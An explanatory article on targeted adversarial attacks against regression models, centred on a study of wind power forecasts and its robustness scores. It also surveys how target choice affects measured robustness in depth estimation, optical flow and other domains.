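# Automatically generating realistic adversarial targets for testing regression models

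## What is a targeted attack on a regression model?

A regression model outputs one or more numbers on a continuous scale, such as tomorrow's electricity price, the angle of a steering wheel, or the rainfall at every point on a map. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A targeted attack on a regression model is a small, deliberate change to the input that brings the output close to a value, curve or map the attacker chose in advance. Someone might do this to move an energy market. Evaluators also run these attacks on models they are responsible for, before anyone relies on them, to find out how far the output can be shifted.

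A regression model might forecast a wind farm's output for the next eight hours. Its input, x, contains the farm's power output over the past half day and a weather service's wind speed predictions for the hours ahead. Its output, f(x), is eight numbers, one per hour, each between 0 (no power) and 1 (full capacity). A grid operator uses them to decide how much other generation to schedule. A good model keeps f(x) close to y, the sequence the farm actually produces. An attacker could add a small amount to each predicted wind speed before it reaches the model. If δ is the whole set of changes, the model receives x + δ, and the operator gets the attacked forecast f(x + δ) instead of the clean forecast f(x).

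A small δ can matter because the output moves by roughly the sum of many small effects, one per input. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, write this as f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is the table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Suppose the model reads a weather map with 10,000 grid points, and a change of 1 m/s at any single point moves one hour's forecast by only 0.001, upwards at some points and downwards at others. An attacker who changes every wind speed by 0.1 m/s, always in the direction that raises the forecast, raises it by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, enough to go from no power to full capacity. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel and the forecast typically moves by about 0.01.

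Real networks are not linear, but experiments on them still show a gap between chosen and random changes. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on models that estimate a person's drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals. The goal was to raise the output by 0.2, on scales where the average output lay between about 0.24 and 0.54. The attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, while random noise of about the same size never did. In a driving example from *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a change to a camera image too faint for a person to see moves the predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

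A classifier's internal scores can shift a good deal before the label changes, so some changes to the input have no visible effect. Balda and colleagues point out that regression has no natural margin of this kind. Any change in the output is enough for an attack to succeed.

### The perturbation budget and three kinds of attack

Without a limit on δ, an attack could replace a storm with a calm day, and any sound model would be correct to forecast no power. Evaluators therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, that caps how much the input may change. The most common form is a limit on the L∞ norm, which caps the change to each input value separately, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that in an image this allows any number of pixels to change, each by up to the limit. For the wind farm, ε might be 0.5 m/s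 on each predicted wind speed, small enough to pass for ordinary error in a weather forecast.

Within the budget, an attacker can want three different things. In an **untargeted attack** the aim is simply the largest possible error:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here L is a loss function, which measures the distance between two outputs, for example as the squared difference averaged over the eight hours. The attacker looks for the change within the budget that makes the forecast most wrong.

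However, nobody knows y when the forecast is made. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attack a model that predicts a full day of electricity prices, and they use the clean forecast plus a little random noise in place of y. Without the noise, the attack would start from the squared difference between the clean forecast and itself, which is zero, its lowest possible value. The slope at that point is also zero, so an attacker who follows the slope would have no direction to go in.

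An untargeted attack can easily produce a forecast so strange that the operator throws it out. A **semi-targeted attack** avoids this by confining the output to a region, with a lower bound a and an upper bound b for each hour h:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and aₕ ≤ f(x + δ)ₕ ≤ bₕ for every h

The attacker still wants a bad forecast, but one that stays, say, between 0.5 and 0.7 of capacity throughout.

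In a **targeted attack** the attacker writes down the exact output wanted. This is the adversarial target, yₐ, and the problem turns from a maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise L(f(x + δ), yₐ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The attacker looks for the allowed change that brings the forecast as close as possible to the target yₐ. *Fre-CW* (2025) defines targeted attacks on forecasting in the same way. For the wind farm, yₐ could be a steady climb from 0.2 to 0.9 on a morning when the wind is about to drop. The true outcome y no longer appears in the formula, so the attacker does not need it.

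The literature uses "targeted" more loosely. Meng and colleagues speak of a "target attack" when they want the output to rise by at least t, and Zhang and colleagues call an attack targeted if it makes the steering angle bigger. Both goals specify a region rather than an exact value, so they are semi-targeted by the definitions above.

### How an attacker finds the change

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a targeted attack it runs as follows.

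1. Start from the true input, x₀ = x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model, measure the loss between its forecast and the target, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The gradient holds one number per input value, and its sign shows whether raising that value would increase or reduce the loss.
3. Move every input value by a small fixed step, α, in the direction that reduces the loss.
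4. Clip. Wherever a value has drifted more than ε from where it began, set it back to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In one line, for round k:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), yₐ)) )

For an untargeted attack the minus sign becomes a plus and y, or its stand-in, replaces yₐ.

The shape of the target affects the attack in the second step. With squared error, the gradient for one input is a sum over the eight hours. Each hour contributes the gap between forecast and target, multiplied by how strongly the input affects that hour's forecast. Raising the predicted wind speed at three o'clock may bring the three o'clock forecast closer to the target but push the four o'clock forecast further away. PGD raises or lowers the input depending on which effect is larger in total.

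Kortmann and Cramer run ten rounds with a step size of α = 4ε/30. With a budget ε of 0.5 m/s, each step would be about 0.07 m/s, and a wind speed that moved in the same direction every round would reach the limit in the eighth. They then remove any solar generation at night and any negative wind power that the gradient steps produced, since either would reveal the attack.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes PGD alongside two simpler methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps from the original input, and PGD adds a random start, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. Many authors use the name PGD for both BIM and PGD.

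Projected gradient descent became the default attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which they took as a sign that no other gradient-based method would do much better. This is good evidence for untargeted attacks on image classifiers, but it is less clear how far it applies to an attacker who wants a model to output one particular curve. Kortmann and Cramer remark that their procedure only takes steps towards a solution and doesn't solve the problem, so when an attack misses its target, some other input the attacker was allowed to use may still have produced it.

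Computing the gradient requires the model's internal weights. Attackers who have them have white-box access, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attackers often train a substitute model, attack it, and reuse the result on the original model. Meng and colleagues found that this works between quite different regression models. Changes they computed on a simple linear model also fooled a neural network, and vice versa. Evaluators normally have the weights and use them, because they want to measure the worst case.

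The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to give the correct output on the attacked inputs. This makes models harder to manipulate but usually less accurate on clean data.

### Why choosing the target is harder than for a classifier

Everything so far has a close counterpart in classification, where researchers developed most of these methods, but the choice of target does not. A classifier that sorts handwritten digits has nine wrong answers for each image, and an evaluator can try all nine. Carlini and Wagner attacked every incorrect class and reported results for the easiest, the hardest and a randomly chosen one. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) builds this idea into the attack, which targets a new wrong class at each restart until it has tried them all.

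A long list of classes makes it harder to test every target. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and Carlini and Wagner used only a sample of 100 of them. AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool of the RobustBench robustness benchmark, targets only the nine wrong classes that the model rates most likely. This saves computing time but can miss successful attacks. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) found photographs on which AutoAttack failed but an attack on the class ranked 18th or 52nd succeeded. The choice of target can therefore change the test result even when the list is finite. With enough computing time, however, a tester could still try every wrong class. At AutoAttack's 100 rounds per target, all 999 would take about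 100,000 rounds per photograph.

In classification, an untargeted attack can also substitute for targeted ones. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a more efficient, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the successful result closest to the original input. If a strong untargeted attack fails on a classifier, the evaluator has some reason to think that targeted attacks would fail too. For the wind farm, an untargeted attack gives the largest error the attacker could find, which is little evidence of whether the attacker could also produce a gentle, believable ramp at the wrong time of day.

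Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Interaction Attack* that most attacks on regression models had been untargeted because these models can have "infinitely many possible outcomes", while classifiers have a finite set of labels. Targeted attacks are still in the minority for tabular data, the rows and columns of ordinary databases. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counts the goals of 61 attacks, of which 38 are untargeted only, and finds that regression has received little attention. Su and colleagues say much the same of forecasting.

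The choice of target hardly matters for a model with a single output, such as a drowsiness score, even though the score has infinitely many wrong values. Neural networks are normally continuous functions, so the scores reachable within the budget form an unbroken interval. Once an evaluator has found the highest and lowest reachable scores, every value in between is known to be reachable too. Nearly every goal an attacker could have is to raise the score by t, lower it by t, or move it into a given range.

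That reasoning fails with eight outputs. The evaluator can find the highest and lowest attainable forecast for each hour and still not know whether an attacker can raise the first hour while lowering the last. The same wind speeds affect several hours' forecasts, so raising one may also raise its neighbours. Even if the attacker only chooses "up" or "down" for each hour, there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and almost 17 million for the 24 hourly prices that Kortmann and Cramer's model predicts.

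The number of possible targets also depends on the size of the output, and setting a tolerance makes it possible to count them. Koren and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output comes within a set distance of the target. If an evaluator sets that distance at 0.05 for each hour, ten targets cover a single output between 0 and 1. Covering all eight-hour forecasts takes 10⁸, or 100 million, targets, which would take more than three years for one input at one attack per second. A map with 10,000 points would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ targets.

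Most of those curves are too implausible for any operator to believe, and many others are probably beyond what the model can output under the budget. But nobody has a list of the remaining curves, as the designer of a classifier has a list of classes. Someone has to choose the targets, and the evaluation covers only those. A model that resists attacks targeting a rising curve, a falling curve and a flat one might still be vulnerable to an attack targeting a sudden dip in the fifth hour.

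## What did hand-picked targets show about wind power forecasts?

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues at the Fraunhofer energy institute IEE and the University of Kassel in Germany studied two models that forecast wind power eight hours ahead. Earlier attacks on neural-network forecasts had only made the error as large as possible or pushed the forecast up or down. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could dictate the whole curve, for example to make money on an energy market or disrupt the grid, so they drew four target curves and four target bands by hand. The division of attacks into untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted comes from their paper, in which they also call for a way to generate targets automatically.

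### The two models and the budget

One model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), forecasts the power output of a single wind farm. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The model's first part processes the farm's output over the past 12 hours. Its second part forecasts the next eight hours one at a time, combining the predicted wind speed for each hour with its own power forecast for the hour before. Both parts are small, with a single layer of 32 units each. Ten Australian wind farms each had a separate LSTM, trained on data from January 2012 to June 2013 and tested on the second half of 2013.

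The other model forecasts the combined output of all onshore wind farms in Germany. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network best known for recognising images, and here its input is weather maps. Each map gives a predicted wind speed for every cell in a 100 by 85 grid of 10 km squares. To forecast one hour, the CNN uses the maps for that hour and the four hours before it. It runs eight times to produce the eight-hour forecast. The data cover January 2019 to June 2021. The researchers divided them into eight partly overlapping periods, trained a CNN on each, and tested it on the three months that followed.

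Without an attack, the CNN is more accurate than the LSTM. The study measures accuracy by the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared hourly error. The average RMSE was 5.24% of installed capacity for the CNN and 12.90% for the LSTM.

The attacker could change only the predicted wind speeds. The LSTM takes eight of these, one per hour, while the CNN takes 5 × 100 × 85 = 42,500 for every hour of the forecast.

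The perturbation budget for both models was ε = 0.15 standard deviations of the wind speeds in the training data, or about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues based this limit on the Enercon E-115, then the turbine that German operators installed most often. Even where the E-115's output rises most steeply with wind speed, a change of 0.5 m/s should never alter that output by more than 10% of the turbine's rated power. If an attack moves a forecast by much more than that, the model overstates the effect of the wind.

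All the main attacks used projected gradient descent with a step size of 2ε/100, or 0.003. They ran for 100 rounds because doubling that number did not make them more successful, and they started from the true input because a random start had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. For comparison, the authors also tried random noise, drawing it 100 times for each forecast and keeping the most damaging draw.

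### Four curves and four bands

The four target curves were a steady increase, a steady decrease, a constant level and a zigzag. The study describes the first three as realistic scenarios. The authors added the zigzag to find out "how arbitrarily the forecasts can be manipulated", so it tests the limits of the attacker's control rather than representing a plausible goal.

The same four target curves were used for every forecast in the test data, whatever the weather. On some days the wind was picking up, so the increasing target may have been close to the actual values.

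For the semi-targeted attacks, the authors divided the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal bands: low (0 to 0.25), medium (0.25 to 0.5), high (0.5 to 0.75) and very high (0.75 to 1). Projected gradient descent has no built-in way to keep a forecast inside a band, so they subtracted a penalty from the loss, equal to 1,000 times a measure of how far the forecast lies outside the band. Because this weight is so large, the attack mostly moves the forecast toward the band until it is inside, and then increases the error.

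### Three scores for a targeted attack

Evaluators can measure an attack on a classifier by counting how often it produces the wrong label. An attack on a forecast can produce the curve the attacker wanted, or miss that curve and still make the forecast badly wrong. Heinrich and colleagues score robustness to each outcome separately, from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), and then combine the scores.

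The performance robustness score, or PRS, compares the forecast's error under attack with its error on the clean input:

PRS = min( exp( 1 − RMSE(f(x + δ), y) / RMSE(f(x), y) ), 1 )

PRS is 1 if the attack leaves the error unchanged or reduces it, and exp(1 − 2) ≈ 0.37 if the error doubles.

The deformation robustness score, or DRS, compares the forecast's distance from the target before and after the attack:

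DRS = min( exp( 1 − RMSE(f(x), yₐ) / RMSE(f(x + δ), yₐ) ), 1 )

Suppose the clean forecast for a wind farm is 0.4 away from the target, and the attacked forecast is 0.2 away. The distance has halved, so DRS = exp(1 − 0.4/0.2) = 0.37. If the attack cuts the distance to a quarter, DRS drops to 0.05. If it cuts the distance by only a tenth, DRS is 0.89. For a band, the formula uses how far the forecast lies outside the band, counting zero for every hour inside it. In both scores, adding a tiny constant to the denominator prevents division by zero.

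The total adversarial robustness score, or TARS, combines the two:

TARS = (1 + β²) · PRS · DRS / (β² · PRS + DRS)

The evaluator sets β according to how much more DRS matters than PRS. With β = 1, the two count equally and TARS is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A model with a PRS of 0.9 and a DRS of 0.1 gets a TARS of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The authors wanted this because they consider a model robust only if it does well on both scores.

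PRS depends on the relative increase in error, so the same added error gives a more accurate model a lower score. An attack that adds ten percentage points raises the CNN's error from 5.24% to 15.24%, for a PRS of 0.15, and the LSTM's from 12.90% to 22.90%, for a PRS of 0.46. Part of any gap in PRS between the two models therefore comes from the CNN's lower error before the attack.

### What the attacks achieved

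The table gives the average scores that Heinrich and colleagues report for each target. The last three columns describe the CNN after adversarial training.

| Target | LSTM, TARS | CNN, TARS | Trained CNN, TARS | Trained CNN, DRS | Trained CNN, PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Decreasing | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Constant | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
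| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Low band | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Medium band | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| High band | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Very high band | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The LSTM was robust to the attacks. Its DRS for the four curves was between 0.87 and 0.91, which corresponds to closing roughly a tenth of the distance to the target. Even the untargeted attack raised the model's error only from 12.90% to 15.30%, well within the physical yardstick.

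The authors then raised the budget on one example until the forecast closely matched the target. This took an ε of 3.0, which is twenty times the normal budget and equivalent to about 10 m/s. The altered wind speeds also tended to have the same shape as the attacked forecast, so the attacker had to feed in rising wind to get a forecast of rising power. A sound model should respond this way, and the authors suggest that the LSTM behaves physically correctly even under attack.

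An attacker could make the CNN produce almost any forecast. The untargeted attack raised its error from 5.24% to 46.18% of capacity, about four times the shift that the change in wind speed could justify. Random noise within the same budget left the error at 5.22%. For all four target curves, at least three quarters of the test forecasts had a TARS below 0.0000005. A score that low means that the attack either cut the forecast's distance from the target to less than a fifteenth of what it was or increased its error more than fifteenfold. In the study's worked example, changing the wind speed by less than 0.5 m/s at every point moves the forecast close to the increasing curve. The attack raises some wind speeds and lowers others, and the authors describe the differences between the original and altered maps as visible but mostly inconspicuous.

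### When the choice of target starts to matter

The CNN's scores for the four curves range only from 0.00 to 0.01, so testing any one of them would have led to the same conclusion. The zigzag was as easy to produce as the three realistic curves. Testing more targets adds very little when a model fails this completely.

The CNN's PRS ranged from 0.07 for the increasing curve to 0.22 for the zigzag, but this difference reveals little about the model. Once the attacked forecast matches the target, its error is the distance between the target and the wind farms' actual output. The zigzag's higher PRS suggests that it was more often close to that output.

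The scores for the bands also need careful interpretation. The untrained CNN's TARS was at most 0.10 for all of them, yet its DRS ranged from 0.04 for the high band to 0.59 for the low one. The low band's higher score seems to reflect how DRS is calculated rather than resistance to the attack. If the clean forecast already lies inside the band, its distance from the band is zero and DRS is 1, the score for a failed attack. Germany's wind farms produce only around a fifth of their capacity on average, so many clean forecasts must have been in the low band from the start. DRS counts these cases as robustness even though the attacker had nothing to do.

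Adversarial training, using only examples altered by the untargeted attack, made the CNN much harder to manipulate. The same attack could then raise its error only to 7.77%, compared with 46.18% before. However, the CNN's error on clean data rose from 5.24% to 6.22%. The LSTM had less room to improve, and the same training raised its TARS for the four curves from 0.86–0.90 to 0.90–0.93.

The trained CNN's scores differ much more from target to target. TARS runs from 0.69 to 0.79 for the curves and from 0.46 to 0.67 for the bands. With the same model and budget, an evaluator would report 0.79 after trying only the zigzag but 0.46 after trying only the medium band. The targeted attacks also still succeeded on some individual forecasts, which the averages don't show.

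Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between test periods. Across the eight periods, the standard deviation of the score is 0.08 for the constant curve and 0.05 for the zigzag, so a difference of 0.10 between their scores is at most weak evidence of a real gap. The medium band stands out more clearly, with a score of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

DRS also depends on how far the original forecast was from the target, so a low score need not mean that the model has a particular weakness for that target. If an attack can move a forecast by 0.05, DRS is 0.89 when the target is 0.5 away and 0.72 when it is 0.2 away. The medium band lies just above the range where German wind output usually falls, so many forecasts start outside it but close by, which could account for much of its low score. The medium band was also the LSTM's weakest band, and the constant curve was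 the weakest curve for both models. This fits the idea that a target's position matters as well as the model.

The zigzag has the highest TARS of the four curves for the trained CNN, but only because of its PRS. Its DRS of 0.85 is no better than the constant curve's. The attacker moved the forecast proportionally about as far towards the zigzag as towards the constant curve, but reduced its accuracy less.

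The hand-picked targets also seem to have uncovered errors that the untargeted attack missed. If an untargeted attack works perfectly, no other attack within the budget can produce a lower PRS. For the trained CNN, the untargeted attack gave a PRS of 0.82, but seven of the eight hand-picked targets gave lower values, down to 0.61 for the very high band. The model's worst case was therefore considerably worse than the untargeted result implied.

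One possible reason is that the training had prepared the model for that attack. Another is that the gradient in an untargeted attack pushes each hour's forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. If a forecast of 0.1 is slightly too low, the attack pushes it towards zero, which adds at most 0.1 to the error. An attack with a high target pushes the same forecast upwards, which can produce a much larger error.

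### Why the CNN was weaker

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN was so vulnerable because its input has so many dimensions. This fits the fact that small effects add up, since an attacker who can adjust 42,500 wind speeds can combine far more of them than one who can adjust eight. The researchers also cite a study of classifiers in which attacks worked better on higher-dimensional inputs. If they are right, forecasting systems in real use could be even more vulnerable, because many of them also take in air pressure, temperature and humidity.

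The experiment cannot isolate the effect of input size, because the two models differ in many other ways. The CNN has 34 layers, while the LSTM's two parts have one each. Their data come from different countries. The LSTM also relies on past power measurements, which the attacker was not allowed to change. A cleaner test would train the same network on coarser and finer versions of the same maps.

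A large input may give an attacker the opportunity, but the success of the attack also depends heavily on how developers train the model. The CNN with adversarial training has the same number of wind speed inputs as the one without it, yet its TARS for the increasing curve is 0.71 instead of 0.01. To protect regional forecasts, the authors also suggest forecasting individual farms with robust models and scaling the results up to the region. They leave open whether this would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps.

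### The request for automatic targets

The paper advises evaluators to begin with a threat analysis, which identifies the important attack scenarios for an application and the targets or bands that go with them. For instance, a trader who profits from high electricity prices would want the forecast to show too little wind. The paper also recommends computing TARS separately for each target to show where the model is most vulnerable.

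A threat analysis yields a scenario, such as "too little wind tomorrow morning", that a huge number of eight-hour curves would fit. Someone still has to decide how low the curve goes, when it drops and how quickly it recovers. Heinrich and colleagues made these decisions by hand, very carefully by their own account, and ended up with four curves. For future research, they suggest developing techniques for "automatically generating realistic, application-specific adversarial targets", which would make robustness evaluations more comprehensive.

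*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) uses the wind power study's attack as a baseline for its own attack on weather forecasts. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) presents an attack on GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and criticises earlier work on renewable energy, including the wind power study, for pursuing a single forecasting goal in one region. Its own attacks target forecasts of wind speed, temperature and rainfall at locations around the world, and aim to make the model predict extreme weather falsely or miss it when it is coming. People still chose these goals, though they are more varied than those in the earlier work.

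In *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) focus on disguising the altered weather data. Their attack balances damage to the forecast against the risk that a detector will flag the data, and the attacker can adjust that balance.

None of these papers aims to automate the choice of realistic targets. The closest is *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study. It tests a classifier that identifies species by comparing a recording with prototypes, internal patterns the model has learned for each species. The targeted attacks alter a recording so that the model's internal representation of it resembles a randomly chosen prototype. No one has to draw a target, and the three scores from the wind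 power study still apply. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised the average TARS from 0.27 to 0.65.

This works because the classifier has a finite list of prototypes to draw from, which a wind power model lacks. The random choice also doesn't reflect what an attacker might want, because the test was meant to check whether the prototypes remain reliable explanations of the model's decisions.

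## Does the choice of target change the measured robustness?

For the wind power models, the choice of target made almost no difference to measured robustness when a model failed completely and a moderate difference after adversarial training. Studies in other fields report larger differences. Some arise because a model is easier to push towards one output than another, and others only because one target is further from the clean output, so the attack has to change the output more.

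### How other researchers chose their targets

Most studies of targeted attacks on regression models define the target with a short formula or a range. Meng and colleagues designed attacks to raise estimates of drowsiness and reaction time by a fixed 0.2. In *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, Levin, Meng and colleagues attacked a network that estimates body mass index from a photo of a face. An insurer might use such a network to set premiums, so they chose one target range of 18.7 to 24.9 (normal weight), which would make a client look healthier, and another of 30 to 40 (obese), which would sabotage a client's application.

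In that study, the photo had to change more when the estimate had to move farther. The size of the change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A face with an estimate of 25.5, just above the normal range, needed a change of size 72, while one with an estimate of 31.5 needed 312. When a model has a single output, this distance explains much of the difference between targets.

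An attacker has more targets to choose from when a model forecasts a whole series. *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues, 2023) defines three kinds of goal for attacks on models that predict share prices and household electricity use. A directional attack pushes the forecast up or down, an amplitude attack caps it at a threshold, and a temporal attack does either of these within a chosen time window.

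They compared the model's errors before and after each attack using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the share prices, with the same budget and method (PGD), the statistic ranged from 0.04 for capping the price during a 50-day window to 0.71 for pushing the whole series down. It was 0.96 for an untargeted attack. They conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect. However, the low figure for the cap is weak evidence of the model's robustness, because an attack that alters 50 days out of about 250 is meant to leave most of the errors unchanged.

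*Fre-CW* sets the target to y + 0.1·|y| for all six of its datasets, where y is the true future sequence. This target has a serious flaw as a test of harm, because hitting it can make a forecast more accurate. On the dataset ETTh1, one model's clean forecasts were on average 0.42 away from the target. The data are normalised, with typical values no larger than about 1, so the target is only about 0.1 from the truth. The clean forecasts must therefore have been at least 0.3 from the truth on average, and an attack that hit the target exactly would have reduced that error to about 0.1.

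The most flexible approach is to let the user draw the target. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) attacks models that self-driving cars use to predict where nearby vehicles will go. The attacker drives one of those vehicles and slightly alters its path so that the model predicts a future path the attacker has chosen. The altered path must stay within 1 m of the normal one, with speed and acceleration in the usual range for the dataset. The attacker can also weight some points on the target path more than others. In the experiments, later points had the most weight because the car's predicted final position may matter more than its route there.

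Across two models and two datasets, the target paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 m from the path the car actually took. After the attack, the weighted average distance between the prediction and the target was only 0.03 to 0.28 m. But Tan and colleagues also show a target the attack missed, which had the car speeding up sharply. Reaching it would have required looser limits on how the attacker could drive.

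### Some targets are harder to reach than others

The clearest evidence from regression comes from models that estimate depth, the distance from the camera to every point in a photo. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) tried to make these models output a wide range of target depth maps. Some targets made the whole scene closer or further away by 5% or 10%. Others mirrored the scene left to right, turned it upside down, or replaced it with the depth map of a different photo.

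With a budget of 0.02 per colour value, which is too small to see, the attack on an outdoor model reached all the scaled targets with an average error below about 0.5%. For the upside-down scenes, the error stayed at about 15%. An upside-down street starts much further from the clean depth map than a street scaled by 5%, so the attack could have changed the output a lot and still missed the target.

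Distance is only part of the explanation. An attack could make the same model output the depth map of an entirely different scene, such as an open road in place of a street full of cars. The upside-down target seems to be hard because it conflicts with what the model learned from its training photos, in which the road is always at the bottom. Given upside-down photos, the model still predicted that the bottom half was close, although that half now showed the sky. An indoor model, whose training photos have no such strong pattern, was easier to push towards an upside-down scene than towards a mirrored one. A ranking of targets by difficulty for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

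Wong and colleagues also tried to change the predicted distance of one type of object without affecting the rest of the scene. This allows a fairer comparison between targets because the requested change is always the same percentage. When the goal was to move objects 5% closer or further away, the remaining error was about 0.5% for vehicles and vegetation but about 3% for people and traffic signs. Since an attack that did nothing would leave an error of about 5%, the attacks achieved around 90% of the requested change for vehicles but only about 40% for people. An evaluator who tested only vehicles would greatly overestimate how easily an attacker can change a pedestrian's predicted distance.

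Classifiers show a milder version of this effect. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues measured how much an attacker must change an image to get a particular wrong label (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*). They used photos of vegetable seeds, photos of food, and AI-generated images sorted by the program that made them, each at four resolutions. For each collection and resolution, they recorded the mean squared pixel change at which 90% of attacks on the most robust of 16 models succeeded.

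Some target classes needed substantially larger changes than others. A targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one when averaged over all target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times for the hardest class. Because these figures are squared, the typical change to a pixel was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as in an untargeted attack for the average class, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as large for the hardest. The hardest class needed pixel changes only about 17% to 37% larger than the average class did.

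Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues emphasise that this extra difficulty is small. They found no pair of original and target classes for which an attack was practically impossible, and the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks narrowed as the resolution increased. They also prove that the relative difficulty added by choosing the class approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, assuming every class occupies at least a fixed share of all possible images. Regression targets have no such guarantee, because there may be no input that makes a forecasting model output a particular curve, whereas every class of a working classifier has some images that produce it.

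### Optical flow: stopping the motion or reversing it

Optical flow models take two consecutive video frames and estimate how far, and in which direction, each pixel has moved. Robots and self-driving cars can use these estimates to work out what is moving around them.

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues carried out the first attack on these models in *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019). They pasted a small coloured patch, designed to reverse the direction of the arrows, into both frames. A patch covering 0.1% of the image doubled the average error of a network called FlowNetC, from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels. Even a patch covering almost 5% of the image raised SpyNet's error only from 20.3 to 21.0. A later attack by Schrodi and colleagues changed the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch.

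Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, wanted a stronger attack that would measure the worst case. Their attack, PCFA, assumes full access to the network and solves this problem:

minimise AEE(f(x + δ), yₐ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ · √(2IC)

Here x is the pair of frames, I is the number of pixels in a frame, and C is the number of colour channels. AEE, the average endpoint error, is the mean distance in pixels between corresponding arrows in two flow fields. The square root makes the budget independent of image size, so ε₂ = 0.005 always means a typical change of 0.5% of the colour range. A single pixel may change by more if others change by less. The altered frames must also contain only valid colours.

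PCFA adds a large penalty to the loss whenever the change exceeds the budget, then runs 20 steps of an optimiser. The two main targets were zero flow and negative flow. In the zero-flow target, every arrow has length zero, as if nothing in the video were moving. In the negative-flow target, every arrow keeps its length but points the opposite way.

The table shows the results of attacking RAFT, one of the most accurate networks at the time, on driving footage with ε₂ = 0.005. Schmalfuss and colleagues report the distance left after each attack, and the other rows follow from their figures.

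| RAFT, average distance in pixels | Zero flow | Negative flow |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean output to the target | 32.4 | 64.7 |
| From the attacked output to the target | 3.5 | 18.8 |
| Share of the distance covered | 89% | 71% |
| From the clean output to the attacked output | 28.8 to 35.9 | 45.9 to 83.6 |

The starting distance of 32.4 comes from a failed version of the attack that left the output unchanged. Reversing an arrow moves its tip by twice its length, so the negative-flow target starts twice as far away. The last row uses the triangle inequality. An output that starts 64.7 pixels from the target and ends 18.8 pixels from it must have moved between 64.7 − 18.8 = 45.9 and 64.7 + 18.8 = 83.5 pixels (83.6 using the unrounded distances).

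RAFT therefore looks more robust to the negative-flow attack than to the zero-flow attack when scored by how close the attack came to its target, but less robust when scored by how far RAFT's output moved. The negative-flow attack moved the output at least 28% further than the zero-flow attack could have.

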